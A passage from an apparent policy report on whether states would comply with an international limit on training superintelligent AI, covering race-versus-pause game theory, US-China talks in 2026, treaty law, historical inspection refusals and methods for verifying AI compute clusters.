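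Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest and both have a good idea of what building superintelligence requires. By the paper's formulas, a state pauses if its rival does when C is at least 1.6, and pauses even if its rival races when C is at least 8.9. Between these values the states are in a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of victory, winning matters less and the first threshold falls to 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

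When one state is ahead in capability, the two states would join a pause under different conditions. With a gap of 0.2 in the first case, the leader would join at any value of C, but the laggard would join only if C were at least 3.6.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler test. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a careful state beats one that accelerates. If either state accelerates, both bear a cost c. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when

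(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a state gains by accelerating alone. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 2. In Abraham and colleagues' model, states can also earn returns before AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period and careful development earns higher returns in the meantime. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that existential and systemic risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

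### The case for a weaker incentive

A state that cheats successfully is still exposed to the risks of the system it builds. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the power that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be disastrous for that state too, and rivals would have reason to fight before it was finished. Secrecy probably adds to the danger, because outside researchers cannot check the work of a secret laboratory.

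A state might also gain less from defecting than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a long lead. AI might let its owner dominate a rival fifteen levels of capability behind, but not one a single level behind. Such a lead is hard to build if each improvement costs more than the last, while followers can catch up by training cheaply on the leader's outputs or by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies stood at level two or three in 2025, and only level five would keep out a determined major power. A state about to fall permanently behind could turn to sabotage or missile strikes. Even a clearly superior model would not immediately supply drones and other weapons in the numbers needed for military strength.

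These arguments concern an open race, and some of them are weaker when applied to a secret laboratory. Rivals cannot steal from or sabotage a project they do not know about, or copy a model they cannot access. If they are also observing the limit, they make no progress while the violator advances. The other arguments, including the rising cost of each improvement and the time needed to turn software into military strength, apply to secret projects as well.

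Self-improving AI might overcome both obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very rapid improvement also makes humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. A government that wants a permanent advantage would therefore have to rely on the kind of development it is least likely to control.

### How much risk deters a violator

A worked example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a state values compliance at 3, a sole lead at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. It is certain that nobody would detect its cheating, and it believes that its own project would cause a catastrophe with probability r. Cheating is then worth

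10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r

Cheating is worth more than 3 only if r is below 7/110, or about 6.4 percent. If the state values catastrophe at −20 instead, cheating is worth 10 − 30r, which is more than 3 when r is below 7/30, or about 23 percent. A government that accepted Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 percent would comply in the first case and cheat in the second.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does a similar calculation with mutual restraint worth 0. The temptation to build alone disappears when the risk exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. With W = 10 and D = 100, the threshold is 9.1 percent, compared with 6.4 percent when compliance is worth 3. An agreement that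 lets states keep profiting from existing models therefore also reduces the temptation to cheat.

Detection makes cheating even less attractive. Suppose the other parties have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project in time, which would leave the violator with 0. Cheating is then worth half of 10 − 110r, and a government gains from it only if r is below 3.6 percent. If the chance of being stopped in time is 70 percent, even a government that sees no risk does not gain by cheating. The less risk a government sees in the technology, the more inspection is needed to deter it.

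### If the rival will build it anyway

So far the rival has complied. Suppose instead that the state expects its rival to build the system whatever happens, that coming second is worth 0, and that the risk r is the same whoever finishes first. Holding back is then worth −100r. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth

5(1 − r) − 100r

If a state expects its rival to accelerate, it does better by accelerating too, at every risk of catastrophe below 100 percent. Holding back would not prevent the catastrophe, and by accelerating the state might still win. Abraham and colleagues find the same pattern in all their games.

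That conclusion depends on the assumption that a second competitor does not increase the risk. If the rival working alone would run a 10 percent risk, joining is worthwhile only if the risk in a race stays below 14.3 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to raise the risk substantially, partly because safety researchers would have less time to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, arguing instead that no rival is certain to and that a state that starts racing gives the other a reason to follow.

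*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

The higher a state estimates the risk, the less it needs to trust its partner before complying. At r = 10 percent, a state whose partner complies gets −1 from cheating and 3 from complying, so it has no reason to cheat. But it may fear that its partner will build anyway. By the stag-hunt formula, complying is the better choice only if the state thinks its partner is more than 53 percent likely to comply. At r = 30 percent, that threshold falls to 12 percent.

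*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the harm from losing affects how much reassurance a state needs, but not the risk at which the temptation to build alone disappears. If coming second is worth −10 instead of 0, the required confidence at r = 10 percent rises from 53 to 69 percent. A government that regards its rival's victory as a disaster might therefore break an agreement it had no wish to exploit.

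### What leaders would have to believe

MIRI bases its answer to the objection that states would cheat on what leaders believe. A leader convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would see no gain in a secret project, because its success would be fatal. MIRI expects governments that shared its view to accept quite invasive checks, and to pay for better ones if the first proved inadequate. It thinks a fraction of its own concern would be enough to create the political will. The worked example supports this with respect to the motive to cheat. With catastrophe valued at −100, a leader who put the risk at 7 percent would already prefer to comply.

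The objection is that leaders do not believe their own countries' AI would endanger them. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, sounded more alarmed in an article that the Associated Press reported on in September. But he warned that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against China, and he singled out models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Fear of a rival's AI gives a government no reason to stop building its own, and may lead it to build faster.

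Even a government that takes loss of control seriously may trust its own scientists more than its rival's. Whether it cheats depends on the risk it sees in its own project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even actors who try to behave responsibly will disagree about what is safe. As more states become able to build a system that could escape control, the average opinion matters less, because the state with the lowest estimate of the risk has the strongest motive to cheat.

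Roussel and colleagues think the perceived risk is rising. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. They also cite the international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. These are signs of concern, but none of them required a government to give up a model it wanted.

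MIRI's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect compliance only from governments that sign because they fear superintelligence. A government that signed to slow a rival or to satisfy voters would not have that reason to comply.

### When both sides want a warning

Two governments that disagree about the danger of AI may still both want to avoid surprises. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it, without limiting what either could train.

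He thinks that this exchange could serve both sides under three conditions:

- Both expect development to continue.
- Neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.
- The possible cost of an emergency mobilisation by the other side outweighs the benefit of concealment.

The last condition concerns the consequences of surprise. A state that suddenly discovers a rival's hidden advance may put its resources into a crash programme, and the state that hid it then faces a more dangerous race than if it had declared the training run.

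The second condition is the most fragile. If a large enough lead is decisive and lasting, a warning gives the follower time to respond and so removes part of the advantage the leader hopes to gain. The follower might welcome such an agreement, but the leader would have no reason to join. Daley assumes a shared interest in warning without claiming to know that the conditions hold, and writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Even with that interest, monitors have to discover a run before the developer has trained and copied the model, because after that they can no longer prevent the run.

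A limit on training would require more of states than Daley's agreement does, because they would have to give up progress as well as secrecy. If the United States and China could not exchange warnings, a limit would be much less likely to succeed.

### What the two governments did in 2026

After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said that the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. Little had come of it by mid-September, according to the Associated Press. Then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for slower AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it. He also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold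 War playbook.

The September summit in Washington produced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents.

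On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He still expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Asked how this fitted with the technological race, he called the two matters "very different" and said of the American lead, "We must stay ahead." *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes both remarks, along with Trump's claim that "whoever wins SI wins". By Trump's account, he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA reports that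 Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the same summit.

The two governments were willing to discuss accidents, testing and the command of weapons, areas where cooperation would not directly reduce either side's capabilities, but none of this limited training. The governments expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

American officials and outside commentators disagree about whether China would benefit from limits on AI. Trump has said that regulation could let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, his adviser, said that a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China" because nobody could verify Chinese compliance. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China would lose by slowing down, because its models are closing the gap with American ones and it is adding power stations much faster than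 the United States. On this view, a ceiling would stop China just as these advantages began to matter.

The two claims largely concern different slowdowns. China would gain if only American companies slowed down, whether by law or because China cheated, but a slowdown that bound both countries would preserve the American lead. The Brussels Times article makes this distinction and suggests that Beijing read Amodei's proposal as the second kind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the talks were difficult because China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up.

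If China expected to catch up, it might prefer a continued race to a binding freeze, unless trade pressure or the danger of the race changed its calculation. With that preference, it would have no reason to negotiate a limit it believed other states could enforce, but it would gladly sign one it was confident of evading, as Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing intends to do. A refusal in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against a plan to sign and cheat.

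The evidence that China refused a slower pace is weaker than American officials suggest. Sacks said China had "already rejected" one, but the Associated Press report mentions no formal proposal that it turned down. The Brussels Times says only that Xi did not agree to slow down. The foreign ministry was responding to an essay that combined a slowdown with chip restrictions on China, so its criticism does not show how Beijing would answer an offer that treated both countries alike.

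Public statements are poor evidence of incentives, because a government that means to comply and one that means to cheat would both say they favour responsible rules. A government that wants an agreement may also exaggerate its reluctance in order to get better terms. When Trump says the winner of the race wins everything, he may be giving his considered view, justifying light regulation at home or bargaining with Xi. The statements do show which commitments leaders are prepared to defend in public, and in 2026 neither Trump nor Xi defended a limit on training.

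Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence, but the evidence is mixed. In September 2026 the US defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which is consistent with expecting AI to decide wars. Yet the United States also licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Chinese companies released their models for anyone to use. Neither policy makes much sense for a state that believes a narrow lead will bring permanent supremacy. Commercial motives may explain both, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and the Chinese developers want users abroad.

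The incident channel could be a more direct test of Daley's conditions. A government that used it to report an accident in one of its leading laboratories would reveal something about that laboratory's work and show that it valued mutual warning more than secrecy.

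## Sovereignty and the state that refuses inspection

A state that can keep inspectors out can break a compute limit without having to hide a laboratory. Because states are sovereign, foreign officials need permission to enter their territory, but a government can give that permission in advance by treaty, and many have done so. If it then turns inspectors away, it breaks the treaty. It is less clear what else the other parties can conclude from the refusal, because states that comply with the limit also have reasons to keep foreigners out of their data centres.

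### What sovereignty means in treaty law

The law of treaties comes from custom and from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it without ratifying it, but accepts much of it as custom. Four rules matter here:

- A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so it cannot impose duties on a non-party state.
- A party must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse.
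- A party may withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree.
- If one party commits a serious breach, the others may, under certain conditions, suspend the treaty themselves.

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that a state does not give up its sovereignty by promising access to its territory. Germany had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it, but in 1921 it turned away the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions for Poland. The court ruled against Germany because the right to make binding promises is itself part of sovereignty.

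Promises to admit inspectors work in the same way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the United States and China have joined, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft instead lets the United States and China veto challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this control because no AI agreement could work without their participation, so the veto is a political concession rather than a requirement of sovereignty.

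### Four ways to refuse

States can keep inspectors out in four ways, which differ in law and in what the other parties find out.

| What the state does | Legal position | What the other parties know |
|---|---|---|
| Never joins | No breach | Only what they can learn from outside |
| Joins but bars inspectors | A breach, if the state had promised access | That the state has broken its promise, but not why |
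| Delays or restricts inspectors | Often in dispute | Part of the picture, with possible gaps |
| Withdraws | Lawful on the treaty's terms | That the state is leaving, usually months ahead |

India and Pakistan, for example, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, so they did not breach it when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The other three kinds of refusal occurred in North Korea, Iraq and Russia.

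### North Korea bars inspectors and withdraws

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. It said it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, only once, but samples from its plant at Yongbyon indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the sites a state has declared. It wanted to see two places where it suspected North Korea stored waste from undeclared work. North Korea refused, saying these were military sites, accused the agency of bias, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

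The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice but suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice expired, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. After that deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It withdrew in January 2003, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

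The inspections gave the other parties ample warning, since North Korea's refusal came more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test, but those parties did not find a response that stopped the programme. The withdrawal clause also helped North Korea, which could build up its plant and expertise as a member and then leave with both.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft AI agreement, proposes harsher terms for leaving. A withdrawing state would have twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that it could use to build superintelligence. The remaining parties could still act against it after that if it raced to build superintelligence. Such a clause is legally possible because international law allows a treaty to contain duties that outlast membership. But a government determined to leave could ignore the duty to disarm first, as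 North Korea ignored its duty to admit inspectors. The clause would mainly help the other parties see that the state was breaking its word, long before it had built anything.

### Iraq restricts inspectors

Inspections in Iraq had a different legal basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to admit inspectors. Such orders are binding because states accept the Council's authority when they join the United Nations, but the United States and China could each veto an order against themselves.

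Iraq had concealed much of its earlier weapons work, so the inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them and in 1998 stopped cooperating. They left in December of that year, just before American and British air strikes. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and left again before the invasion of March 2003. The occupying powers then searched the country and found no stockpiles. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

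Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguards. Almost all the obstructed visits were to palaces or sites connected to that office, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discussed whether the latest request would endanger the regime.

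American leaders took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but this did not change the official view. In 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes continued. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they thought Iraq was skilled at concealment and expected it to leave little direct evidence.

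Coe and Vaynman believe that without this danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is hard to establish because the American government also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons and might not have accepted a clean report. Iraq also meant to resume its weapons programs later, so it was not entirely innocent. Still, the inference from Iraq's refusal that it had hidden weapons was wrong, and it contributed to the war.

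### Russia suspends New START inspections

New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. The pandemic had already interrupted inspections, and in 2022 Russia declined to resume them. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

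Suspending a treaty is a step between barring inspectors and withdrawing. New START had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. President Putin complained that Western governments had helped Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The complaint may have been a pretext, but a state that was keeping to the treaty's limits could have had the same worry.

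After inspections stopped, the United States could still count Russian missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, though it lost its best means of checking how many warheads a missile carried. A compute agreement would be harder to verify without inspections, because a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

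### Why a compliant state may refuse

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory around this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. In their model, one state may arm and another wants to know whether it is doing so. The first state can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on its own intelligence, or it can accept monitoring. Monitoring makes a violation easier to detect, but it may also reveal things, such as the layout of a base, that would help the second state in a war or an arms race.

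An agreement therefore requires enough openness for monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, the states cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

If inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum to the inspection it could accept. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of a violation as soon as it began, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Both states would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasted. On this view, secrecy is a greater obstacle to arms control than greed or mistrust.

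The result is somewhat too optimistic for a compute agreement because it assumes the second state can respond to a violation as quickly as it could have without a deal. A state that had switched off its chips and moved its researchers to other work would need time to restart, so monitoring would have to catch the violator early enough to make up for that delay.

The historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the building of such large ships. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

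The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show how states can reduce the problem. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time of any place connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections in their own plants either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for intrusive access to just one production site. It had also developed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. The two governments signed the treaty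 in 1987.

Much of this evidence comes from officials' accounts of what they feared, and an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could also have cited the danger of spying. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, as does Vaynman's later book, which argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, between the two rounds of INF talks, so the new inspection methods were probably not the only reason for the second round's success.

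### Technologies with mixed civilian and military use

The conflict between proof and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to distinguish. It also considers how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology reveals much more than the treaty covers.

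| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s | Agreements with few or restricted inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | Almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

States accepted close inspection under the NPT because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector learns little there about tanks or aircraft. Inspectors have to go inside because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. In 1967 West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it raised no wider military concern. It even saw an advantage in inspections, since Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building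 a bomb.

Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and both superpowers used satellites for many military and commercial purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, and that inspections might reveal too much. All three rounds of talks between the superpowers from 1978 to 1989 failed.

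Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category and conclude that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Like Dodge and Hochberg's argument about legal briefs and phishing, this conclusion applies mainly to rules on how states use AI, whereas a ban on large training runs covers both civilian and military projects. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make mechanised armies easier to limit. The cost to the economy would have been enormous, and a ban on large training runs also burdens civilian users to make verification easier.

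Secrecy is still a problem. Daley points out that inspectors who check the size of a training run may also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A compute agreement is therefore more like one on warships than one on cyber weapons, except that nobody can check a limit on training from outside the building.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on a technology, they could agree on how to use it instead. The other parties would then respond only after someone had done harm. That may be acceptable for interference with satellites, but it does not help supporters of a compute limit who fear an AI system that nobody can bring back under control.

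### Three inspections or seven

Fear of spying can obstruct an agreement that both sides say they want. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed some inspections, but every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Daley stresses that the numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

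Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side in doubt. Politicians and officials on the other side, some of whom oppose the agreement anyway, use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, for instance, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

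AI could speed up this cycle. Better analysis can find a forbidden training run in data that would once have revealed nothing, but it can also extract secrets from data that a state thought harmless. Simple reports on chip use, collected over time, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from records that inspectors collect today. Better monitoring technology could therefore make it less willing to admit inspectors.

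Daley proposes agreeing on realistic tests of verification methods before negotiators take fixed positions. The INF talks suggest that the cycle can also run in reverse, since the United States asked for less access and got a treaty. The negotiators of 1963 took another approach and banned only the nuclear tests they could verify from a distance. An AI agreement might similarly limit large data centres without restricting what the chips inside them compute. But the superpowers continued to test underground for decades, and states under such an agreement could continue to train AI on their permitted chips.

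### What a refusal proves

Both violators and compliant states refuse inspections, so the other parties have to estimate how likely a refusal is to conceal a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of states violate the agreement, that violators refuse 90 percent of inspections, and that compliant states refuse 30 percent. Out of 1,000 inspection requests, 100 go to violators, who refuse 90, and 900 go to compliant states, which refuse 270. Violators account for 90 of the 360 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 25 percent.

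If the parties punished every state that refused, three out of four punished states would be compliant. Suppose instead that inspections protect secrets so well that compliant states refuse only 5 percent of the time, or 45 times. Violators then account for 90 of 135 refusals, so a state that refuses has a 67 percent probability of being in violation.

The result also depends on how common violations are to begin with:

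| Share of states that violate | Probability of a violation after a refusal, if compliant states refuse 30% of the time | The same, if they refuse 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 30% | 56% | 89% |

People who already expect widespread cheating will take a state's refusal of inspection as a sign of guilt, while others will think it means almost nothing. Both groups may be reasoning correctly from different assumptions about how common cheating is.

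A second refusal by the same state adds less evidence than the first. If the two refusals were independent, the second would raise the probability in the first example from 25 to 50 percent, but a government that fears spying will refuse every time for the same reason. Iraq repeatedly turned inspectors away from its palaces, and each new refusal added little to what the first had shown.

Violators may also adapt. If refusing looks damning, some will admit the inspectors and hope to hide the evidence. If only half of violators refuse, while compliant states refuse 5 percent of the time, the probability that a refusing state is a violator falls from 67 percent to 53 percent. But inspectors then get into the other half's sites, where they may find evidence.

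A treaty can also make the inference less important by penalising the refusal itself. A state that barred inspectors from a declared data centre might lose its supply of new chips until it let them in, whatever its reason for refusing. The other parties would not have to prove that it was hiding anything. This would also discourage innocent refusals, but only if the state valued the chips more than the secrets it was protecting. A penalty also seems fairer, and states are more likely to accept it in advance, if they can satisfy the inspectors without revealing much.

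### Whether inspectors can check an AI cluster without learning its secrets

Such inspections do not yet exist for AI clusters in a form that rival powers could rely on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could spread large training runs over many small sites and that armed forces would use AI for secret work.

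Their method has three steps:

1. As the chips work, the system produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix what the data and code were without revealing them.
2. The inspected state later sends the data and code, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. The commitments prove that it has not substituted anything.
3. A program there tests whether the computation followed the rules, and the inspecting state receives only the result.

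The commitments could come from security features already present in some leading AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install such devices within months of focused work, although the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years. A rival would also find those features hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

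None of this eliminates the need for visits, because both sides would have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously for tampering. Armed forces may not want a rival even to know where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location.

Daley is more cautious. Recent research has measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but he notes that this does not show a complete system would withstand a determined state. He calls it conjecture that monitoring under those conditions could prove compliance without revealing other secrets. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first and to use less intrusive methods later. They admit that their proposed agreement risks leaking sensitive information.

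Neutral inspectors could help if both sides trusted them to report violations and nothing else. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may doubt the inspectors' impartiality or fear that its rival has placed spies among them, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

These methods also apply only to clusters that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily show what a declared site is doing, but has great difficulty proving that no other site exists. If the other parties suspected a secret cluster inside an intelligence headquarters, they would face the problem of Saddam's palaces again. The inspection would at least be simpler, since it would only have to establish whether the building contained a large number of AI chips. The host could cover documents and screens while the inspectors looked at power lines and cooling equipment. A government might accept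 this at an ordinary military base, but would probably still refuse it at its most secret sites.

For the first years of an agreement, the 30 percent in the example is probably a safer guide than the 5 percent. A refusal would justify further investigation but would, on its own, be poor evidence of a secret laboratory.

### States that never join

A state outside the agreement has not promised to admit inspectors, so it can refuse them without breaking a promise. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a halt cannot fully remove the danger without worldwide membership, since one reckless project elsewhere could undo everyone else's restraint. Even harmless outsiders are a burden, because members have to monitor them. The burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, and it could deter small countries from joining. The team therefore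 wants rich founding members to bear most of the early cost. New members would also get technical help and access to the coalition's computers for approved uses.

Work could also move abroad. A member might secretly run a project with an outsider, or its researchers might emigrate. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so even a few emigrants could make a difference. The MIRI draft would forbid members and their citizens to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Members would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations and pay former AI developers to do safer work. A state may make laws for its own citizens abroad, so these rules do not require the outsider's consent. But its police cannot arrest anyone on the outsider's territory, and the rules might not deter a well-paid researcher who never intended to return.

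The team mainly proposes denying chips to countries that stay out. The supply chain depends on the designers and manufacturers of processors, and on three Korean and American companies that dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Inspectors would monitor how the coalition's computers were used, so outsiders could not rent them for forbidden work. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders would also face bans on selling AI services to members. Most countries with many chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so this pressure could be considerable.

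Better algorithms could weaken this policy over time. If outsiders kept up the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a project would need about 1/81 as many chips after four years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a state with few chips would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if most of the progress comes from large laboratories that the agreement would stop, but less so if small groups can make that progress with little computing power.

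In extreme cases, the draft would permit members to sabotage or destroy an outsider's project. The outsider has not consented to this, and the members cannot create the right by agreeing among themselves. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The members would have to obtain that approval, argue that a dangerous AI project amounts to an attack, or break the law.

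All these measures depend on the outsider being weaker than the coalition. They would not work against the United States or China, which are too large to isolate. China also has its own chip makers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

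## Secret laboratories under earlier treaties

A state that wants to break a compute limit secretly has to sign the agreement, claim to comply and hide the work. Some states have broken earlier treaties this way. Four well-known cases differ in what the other parties were allowed to inspect and how they discovered the violations.

| Case | Promise | Breach | How others found out | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
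| Soviet biological weapons, until 1992 | No biological weapons | Dozens of laboratories and factories | Defectors | None |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, until 1991 | No nuclear weapons | Secret uranium enrichment | Iraq's defeat in a war | In practice, declared sites only |
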